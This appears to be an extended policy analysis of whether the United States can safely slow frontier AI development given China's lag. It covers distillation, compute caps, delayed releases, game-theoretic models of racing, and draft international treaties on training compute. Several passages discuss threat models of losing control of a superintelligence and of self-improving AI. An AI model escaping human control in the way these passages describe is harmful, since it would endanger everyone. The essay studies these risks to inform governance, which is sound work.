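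The analysis estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow it this way. The larger estimate is roughly the sum of Epoch AI's seven-month average and the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation. It may be too low by the author's own reasoning, because the author believes that American companies' unreleased models add about two months to the real lead and that the other kinds of following shorten China's lag beyond what distillation does. Adding just the two months would bring the estimate to more than 15 months.

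None of these figures shows how fast Chinese developers would advance alone. The Institute for Progress, for example, calculated its 13-month gap from the difference in compute. If both sides had the same methods and their effective compute grew at the same rate, China would advance as fast as the leader but stay 13 months behind indefinitely.

Chinese developers would have to advance more slowly than the leader for a while to fall from 6.5 months behind to 13. How much more slowly depends on how long the change takes. If it took one year, they would make 5.5 months of progress in that time, which is 46% of the leader's pace. If it took two years, they would advance at 73% of the leader's pace.

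To estimate a follower's pace without the leader's help, researchers would need to know how fast its chips and methods would improve on their own. If the leader's effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a follower at half that pace grows about 3.6-fold (the square root of 13). A follower whose computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as world chip sales do, would match that even if its methods became only 1.4 times as efficient each year. Half pace is therefore a rather pessimistic assumption about China's developers, unless chip controls also keep their computing power from growing. The best evidence would come from a well-funded developer that had stopped learning from American models, as ByteDance may have done, but it would take a year or more of results to distinguish its pace from the normal variation between model releases.

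A halt also wouldn't remove the leader's help at once. American companies' best models would still be on sale, and Chinese developers could keep learning from them until they matched them. The halt would slow followers mostly after they caught up, when they had no better model to copy. They might take close to 6.5 months to catch up and then, at half pace, another 13 months to build a 6.5-month lead of their own. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, especially if the worry is that China would go on to push the frontier much further.

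### Limits on inputs

ChinaTalk applies its argument to two kinds of restraint. The first restricts what developers may use, for example by capping their compute or limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. The author expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it.

One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so losing a large share of compute sets the leader back less than one might expect. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, halving the leader's computing power would set it back by about 3.2 months (12 × ln(2) / ln(13)). Giving up three-quarters would set it back by 6.5 months, the whole lead in the example. These results depend heavily on the growth rate, and if effective compute grew only fourfold a year, the same halving would set the leader back by six months.

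A cut of this kind sets developers back once, while a freeze sets them back further every year. Suppose computing power normally grows 2.5-fold a year and the law holds American developers to the amount they have now. Better methods would still let them advance at about 64% of their old pace, so a follower that hadn't slowed would gain 4.3 months on them each year. A 6.5-month lead would last about 18 months. It would probably run out sooner, because developers also need computing power for the experiments that improve their methods.

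Ordinary safety rules would slow the leader far less than a freeze. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years and argues that safety rules would shorten that lead so little that "even the sign is uncertain". Copying makes the lead in actual models shorter, but the argument still works for a rule that delays the leader by a few weeks.

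The effect of limits on automated research is harder to estimate. Amodei proposes that US law should stop developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But both delays are shorter than 6.5 months, so the United States could adopt this rule alone and probably stay ahead even if China didn't slow down.

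Lifland objects that such a delay is much too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". If he is right, even the 25-month delay in the worked example's most favourable case isn't enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. On this plan, the lead would only have to last through the negotiations.

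### Delayed releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building but hold each model longer before release for safety testing. The author expects this to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it. If following the United States saves China about six months, and American companies hold their models for six more months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from.

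The effect depends on how much a follower needs those models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese developer matches it in October. If the company instead waits until September to release it, a developer that depends entirely on the release would match it the following April, so the real lead would grow from nine months to 15. A developer that doesn't need the release would still match it in October. The real lead would still be nine months, but anyone comparing release dates would see the lag fall from seven months to one. A government watching only public models could easily mistake this for China catching up.

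Anthropic's Mythos model is the closest we have to a test. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of the year, while IAPS expected this by February 2027. Those dates are six to eight months after June, but 10 to 12 months after Anthropic first had the model. We would expect this if followers start learning in earnest from a model only after its release. But both dates are forecasts, one from an interested party, and Mythos may have been an unusually large advance that would have taken longer to match even without the delay.

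Delayed release best protects the lead, but it has a serious weakness as a form of restraint. It does the least about the danger of AI improving itself, because the company can still use the unreleased model. The ChinaTalk author acknowledges that the policy doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. A developer could spend the six months having the model help build its successor, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk took a similar view of what companies would accept. He said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

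Slowing down would also cost the companies money. ChinaTalk accepts this but doubts that the lost revenue would necessarily go to Chinese developers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

### What could keep the followers moving

Chinese developers might have good ideas that they lack the chips to test. DeepSeek has invented methods that other developers use, including one that reduces the memory a model needs and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A shortage of compute can push a company to try risky ideas for saving a lot of it. Epoch AI says that only this kind of invention gives a follower a chance of taking the lead, because copying mainly helps it catch up. It doubts that followers will out-invent rivals who can run many more experiments.

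That argument assumes the leader keeps moving. If the leader stopped, a follower wouldn't need to invent as quickly to pass it. The same problem affects two forecasts by Chinese executives, neither of which was about what would happen if the Americans slowed down. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that in January 2026 Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of passing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. It also reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought three to five years was a realistic time for China to catch up.

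The supply of chips may matter more than ideas. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing both would leave China with about 55% of its compute and set it back roughly another three months at 13-fold growth. Tencent's president has said its model training will slow, and Alibaba's chief executive thinks its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. But the largest Chinese companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and intermediaries may find computers to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

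American restraint could make those controls harder to keep. Chipmakers can now easily sell any chip that doesn't go to China, usually to an American buyer, because cloud companies can't get enough. If a law limited how many chips American developers could use, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to press for sales to China. A cap on American compute would therefore need firm export controls alongside it, or some of the chips it kept from American developers would go to the follower instead.

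Automated research could change this estimate the most. If AI systems doubled a follower's pace, a leader that had stopped would lose its 6.5-month lead in about three months. Chinese developers' relative strength in programming would help them speed up in this way. Epoch AI nevertheless expects automation to favour the side with more compute, which can run more copies of better models. But the leader benefits only if it uses those models for research, and limits on automated research are among the first restrictions that people propose. It is safest for a leader to adopt such limits alone before followers have models good enough to automate research.

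Beijing might also slow its own companies for reasons unrelated to American policy. In *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes that in 2023 Chinese companies held up model releases for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Chinese regulators have mostly worried about political content, but a model that could break into Chinese computer systems would give them another reason to intervene. The 2023 delays applied to releases, so they don't show that Beijing would slow research.

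### The partial pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026, and Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. According to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), the first stage of training will begin in January at the earliest, at least six weeks late, and dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security. Anthropic also won't use a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this period could grow.

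Chinese models didn't visibly catch up with American ones between July and November, and if anything they seemed to fall further behind. Most estimates from those months put the lag at four to seven months, and Tom's Hardware reported that it might grow to nine.

This is weak evidence that a slowdown is safe, mainly because the pauses were small. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research while it delayed the training run. Lifland's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Measurements of the lag can't detect a change of days, since a different choice of tests can move them by a month or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate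 self-improving AI from a critical level of capability, so the rule would add 84 days in all.

It is also too early for Anthropic's delay to have affected public comparisons, because nobody outside the company can yet use the delayed model. Any effect will come in 2027. Meanwhile, the American frontier kept advancing, with Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Google releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Over the same period, the US government restricted rented chips and American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Either change could have held back Chinese developers more than the pauses helped them.

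Outsiders can't check the pause either. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that only Anthropic knows when training was due to start, and that it alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company did tell investors in October, before it sold shares to the public, that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but nobody can say what the company would have achieved without it.

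### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei's condition requires deciding how large a lead is enough, and Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that American policymakers will ever settle on a number. When she visited Washington, several people told her that tighter controls on China would give the United States a bigger lead and make it more comfortable with pacing. She asked how big the lead had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the real obstacle is fear of losing a race, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

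She says that people who see China behind on models find some other Chinese advantage to worry about, such as its electricity supply or researchers returning home. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese developers are short of chips rather than power. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers also don't have much extra text to train on, since only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese.

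The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 supports her. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, one of the newsletter's writers said the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead until the model shattered "that illusion". NDTV reported Sacks's argument that developments like this showed the country could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* cites a columnist's view that China's advances could be a "gift" to American AI companies because they strengthen the case against regulation. Yet Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the same index that had shown an average lag of seven months, so opinion had changed far more than the measured gap.

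Qian's opponents still have good reasons for caution. A government that slowed down too much might not learn of its mistake until a Chinese developer released a better model, which the developer could already have been using privately for months. If AI research is largely automated by then, regaining the lead could be very hard. Qian's points about chips and electricity also apply best to a short slowdown. Over ten years China could build many more chip factories, and its electricity supply would then be a real advantage.

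These reasons justify a margin of safety, but not treating every lead as too small. It's also unclear how much harm a small Chinese lead would do. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model leads to military domination. He thinks Amodei asserts that danger more than demonstrates it.

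A government could decide in advance how much margin to leave for errors in measuring the lead. With a two-month margin, a rule that delayed American developers by two months would require a four-month lead, and one that delayed them by five months would require a seven-month lead. On most measurements the United States is already at least four months ahead of China, and on Epoch AI's average it is just about seven months ahead. Its lead is far too short for a slowdown of many years if China kept going.

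## Whose agreement would a limit on AI need?

A slowdown of many years would need at least China's agreement. Whether anyone else would have to agree depends on how long the limit has to last and how strict it is.

### From two states to dozens

The smallest useful group is the United States and China. Together they host about 82% of the world's AI compute, and the best developer elsewhere, France's Mistral, is perhaps a year behind the frontier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That seems plausible for Mistral, which would probably slow down once it had no newer models to learn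 from.

The United States and China couldn't keep chips from everyone else by themselves, because several of the hardest steps in chipmaking take place in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. If those three countries joined them, the group could count advanced chips as they left the factory and refuse to sell them to outsiders. It still couldn't recover the chips that outsiders already had. If countries other than the United States and China host 18% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, they have 3.6 million, more than twice what OpenAI was using then. American companies own some of these chips and would have to obey the US government, but other owners would not.

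Including Taiwan would also be diplomatically awkward, because China claims the island as its territory and would probably reject any treaty that Taiwan signed as a state. Taiwan's chipmakers might have to follow the rules without Taiwan being a party to the treaty, much as they follow American export law now.

A wider group would include every state able to host a large data centre. University of Oxford researchers found that 24 countries had hardware suitable for training AI. If all of these countries joined, a developer couldn't avoid the limit by renting computers abroad, and inspectors could check the chips on site. The countries still couldn't stop people from running models they had already downloaded or thinking of better methods.

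A stricter limit needs the agreement of more of these states. If a developer had one month for a training run and its chips worked at a fifth of their rated speed, it would need about 100,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations, a total the largest runs probably passed in 2025. At the price Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost about $3 billion. A run of 10^24 operations would need only about 1,000 H100s, or about $30 million worth. Few countries have a cluster of 100,000 H100s, but a great many companies could afford 1,000. A cap near today's frontier might hold for a while with two signatories, but a cap a hundred times lower would need nearly everyone from the start.

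### Would each leader race if the other held back?

The two leaders might be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would race even if it knew that the other was holding back. Or they might be in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates the trust dilemma with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

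| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each country does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable.

Raising the reward for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma.

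| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each country gets more by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 1, although both could have had 10.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. People who want America to race tend to believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these beliefs imply that racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. And the few people in charge of the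 system would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier.

For these reasons, they give racing alone a low value. With their payoffs, the United States does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is above one in nine. (If that chance is q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q).) They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

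But the same paper has an example in which a government would need far more assurance. In it, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America stops, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead, and would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build one. It needs more assurance here because racing alone is nearly as good as mutual restraint, with a 90% chance of survival instead of 100%, whereas in the payoff table it is worth only a fifth as much.

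Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a smaller problem for limits on superintelligence, since outsiders can already see the largest data centres and a government could keep its military computing elsewhere.

### RAND's model of when states accelerate

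In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a mathematical model to work out which dilemma applies. Two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one builds AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B, the value of using AGI once it exists.

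If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Whenever either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war.

If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is worth more than the cost:

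(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the cost c is larger than the gain, the two countries are in what the paper calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma. If one country is already accelerating, both bear the cost anyway, so the other is always better off accelerating too.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 before subtracting the cost. The table gives one country's expected payoff for one cost below 16 and one above.

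| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

A country that breaks an agreement to keep to the baseline gets 66 instead of 60 if the cost is 10, but only 46 if the cost is 30.

In another version, the countries keep choosing until AGI arrives and earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country commits to one pace for the whole period, mutual restraint is stable when

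((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns per round when both keep to the baseline, and F is what it earns per round by accelerating alone. With a cost of 10, the gain from accelerating exceeds the cost by 6. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each year, a country must earn 6 more a year at the baseline than by accelerating for the agreement to hold. If the chance is 10%, it needs to earn only 0.67 more. An agreement is therefore easier to keep when AGI still seems far away. But companies that release better models sooner usually earn more, so F may well be larger than C. In that case, the income earned before AGI arrives is another reason to accelerate.

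Both paces in the model lead to AGI, so the model is better suited to studying an agreement to go carefully than one to stop. It also assumes that the two countries have equal chances of winning and that they agree about the risks. If the United States had a 90% chance of being first at the baseline pace, accelerating could add at most ten percentage points, so it would be less tempted to accelerate than a country in a close race.

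### If being first decides everything

A decisive first-mover advantage could bring back the prisoner's dilemma. If the winner could dominate the world and the loser would be at its mercy, A − B would be enormous, and even a large downside might not outweigh it. People who favour a race see it roughly this way.

Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that the potential harm from AGI would grow with the benefit of building it first, because a system powerful enough to give its builder total victory could also destroy everything. RAND's model doesn't include this link, and Abraham and colleagues list the omission as a limitation.

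The link is easy to add. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost a country as much as losing the race, and that accelerating makes a catastrophe more likely by a probability r. The cost c is then r(A − B), and the condition for a prisoner's dilemma reduces to

0.5 − x > r

Whatever the size of the prize, a country is tempted to accelerate if doing so adds more to its chance of winning than to the chance of catastrophe. If accelerating while a rival holds back would raise a government's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, the government would race if it thought this added five points to the risk of catastrophe, but not if it thought it added 40. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a government may consider it worse than losing the race, so a smaller added risk would be enough to deter it.

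The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If one would race regardless, the other's best response is to race too, however dangerous it thinks racing is. An agreement therefore needs both governments to take the danger seriously and each to be able to tell whether the other is complying.

### The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written a full treaty text intended to meet these needs. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people went on using existing models. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and other states with power over AI development could join it later. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to sign the treaty.

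The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so a developer could not legally train it again from scratch. Nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, so the treaty's drafters would rather set the limit too low than too high. The parties could change the limit, and would have to lower it as methods improved.

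The rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At a fifth of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations but only 18 days to perform 10^22. The banned runs would therefore be impractical to carry out in secret, but a small unmonitored cluster could still complete some of the runs that need approval.

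To find existing chips, governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. Monitoring only new chips would be easier, but the authors reject it because a secret project would need only a certain number of old chips, even if these soon became a small share of the world's total. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips.

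The treaty also restricts research, since better algorithms could offset the limit on computing. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and they expect governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes. The restriction on research is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a researcher can develop an idea without a large data centre.

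Countries that didn't sign would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. They might then face sanctions and visa bans. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could disrupt the work using "other means at their disposal", which presumably include sabotage and might include force.

Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections could leak secrets. A state that openly broke the treaty could also start training quickly, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a state by a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of today's AI. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller would have little reason to accept such a strict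 treaty.

### Finke's analysis of how an agreement would end

States may be more willing to sign if they know how they could leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how states could leave a similar cap on training compute. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, have signed, and that other states have some ability to develop frontier AI, but far less than the signatories. Finke also assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

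This group would include the United States, France, Britain and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. It would therefore cover the maker of the most advanced lithography machines, but not TSMC's factories in Taiwan or the memory plants in South Korea. Finke expects the signatories to press other states to join, and treats an agreement without those states as a pessimistic case.

Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most instead had procedures for a dissatisfied state to withdraw. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. But developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use that period to prepare for a rapid restart.

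States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, after giving four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free to resume before it finishes. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but one frontier site took only about four, so the notice period should be no longer than four months. That is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements that an earlier study examined.

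Four months looks cautious for a cap near the frontier, since even the fastest country in the Carnegie study needed almost two years from approval to first operation. But the figure wouldn't suit Scher and colleagues' much lower cap, because a country outside the agreement could reach 10^24 operations in a month with about 1,000 H100s, which would fit in an existing building. The signatories might not notice until the run was over, so they would need to bring such a country into the agreement or watch it closely from the start.

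### How to bring in other countries

Several authors have proposed AI counterparts to nuclear institutions. Haydn Belfield wants AI versions of the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the IAEA. The operators of large AI systems would report their computing to their own governments and to the agency, and later the hardware would report it automatically. The agency and the member states would agree on limits, which each country would then make law.

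Aguirre's plan would give members technical help in managing their AI systems and deny other countries the best chips. It would also give the chip-making states a say from the start, whereas under Scher and colleagues' treaty they would have to wait for the two leaders to admit them to the council. Including them early seems wise, since the limit would depend on their factories.

Countries outside the founding group could object that two governments, or a handful, would be setting rules for about 190 others without asking them. Scher and colleagues answer that a small council can change the rules quickly, and that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The shared threat gives other countries a reason to want a limit, but not necessarily one that the United States and China control.

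These agreements would be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because they would restrict the leaders as well. But the leaders would keep the best existing models, most of the chips and nearly all the experience of using them at scale. They could also resume development first if an agreement ended. Many states without nuclear weapons complained of a similar imbalance in the nuclear treaty, and won concessions before they signed.

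Countries would need different offers to agree to a limit. France would give up Mistral's chance to catch up, and the Gulf states would risk a poor return on their planned data centres. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would lose sales if demand for training chips fell. A country with no developer of its own would give up less, and might sign in return for chips to run existing models or protection against AI-enabled attacks. Access to ordinary models would be a weak incentive, because anyone can download a fairly good one.

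Denying chips to outsiders works only if the leaders do it together. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. American pressure on partners that refused to sign an agreement would achieve little if China kept supplying them. If China supported the agreement, these partnerships would help it persuade countries over which the United States has less influence.

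American policy could also remove one possible reward for joining an agreement. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), President Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas. If he carried this out, fewer countries would have large clusters, so an agreement would need fewer signatures, but the United States would have less to offer countries that had not yet joined.

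### What the governments have agreed

In May 2026, China said it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

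US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech before the next summit. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying the two sides expected to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The channel would let either government promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

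Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention slowing development. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even a written version would cover only the military use of AI and would not limit how companies train it.

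A new American restriction on China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new American rules on remote access to chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

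Trump says the two countries could establish safeguards together, but he opposes a general limit. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", though with some bad elements, VOA reports. Since he also believes that whoever wins AI wins, he sees a large benefit in being first and little harm in rushing, a combination that produces a prisoner's dilemma in RAND's model. Some American politicians disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

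Chinese institutions have made more detailed proposals for cooperation, but not for a halt. Chinese researchers wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China. The report recommends coordinating safety tests, checks on whether developers keep their commitments, and incident reports. It also proposes common arrangements for AI agents and open models, and help for countries that lack expertise. Employees of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax contributed, but the report does not represent the position of any company or country. It would have developers set capability thresholds and test for dangerous abilities before deployment, but none of its five main proposals would cap training.

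The same report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Many states would therefore need help to carry out an agreement even if they wanted one.

An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it wouldn't let either government check what the other was training, and an agreement to hold back would depend on that information. Scher and colleagues' plan begins with similar steps to build confidence and openness, so the dialogue could become the first stage of something stricter, though neither government has committed to a second stage.

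## How long could a limit hold as the same capability gets cheaper?

Suppose that the United States and China went beyond an incident channel and capped the size of training runs. The cap would count operations, but the danger depends on what a model can do, and developers get more capability out of the same number of operations every year. If methods become k times as efficient each year, then after t years a run at the cap is worth k^t times as much. It produces a model that would have needed k^t times as many operations on the day the cap began. The value of a capped run therefore grows N-fold in

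t = ln(N) / ln(k) years.

### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of k, about threefold a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trains on. It then treats each year's improvement in methods as equivalent to multiplying both by a constant factor, and finds the factor that best fits past results.

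Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reach a central estimate of sixfold using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

C = s × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is the number of operations in its training, s is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Models of one family share their methods, so comparing large and small members of a family gives s, which averages 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant while b rises that much, ln(F) has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, which means that F falls to about a sixth.

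The researchers had enough data to measure s in only three families, all Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain each year and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold gain. Allowing for statistical error, the estimates range from 1 (no gain) to 50.

MIRI gets its higher figures of 16-fold and 60-fold by looking only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would fall between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an informal guess of tenfold. It warns that developers tune their models for benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress, and that few developers publish how much computing they used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two lower figures, a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei and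 an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of using open models.

| Source | Yearly gain (k) | Range | Time for a tenfold gain | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, informal guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1 year | 2 years |
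| MIRI, median | 16 | 2 to 200 (around a guess of 20) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the size of the largest runs of 2025. If the cap stayed there, developers who obeyed it could match the capability of those runs in two to four years. Making the cap ten times stricter would add only the time in the fourth column, about ten months if methods improve 16-fold a year.

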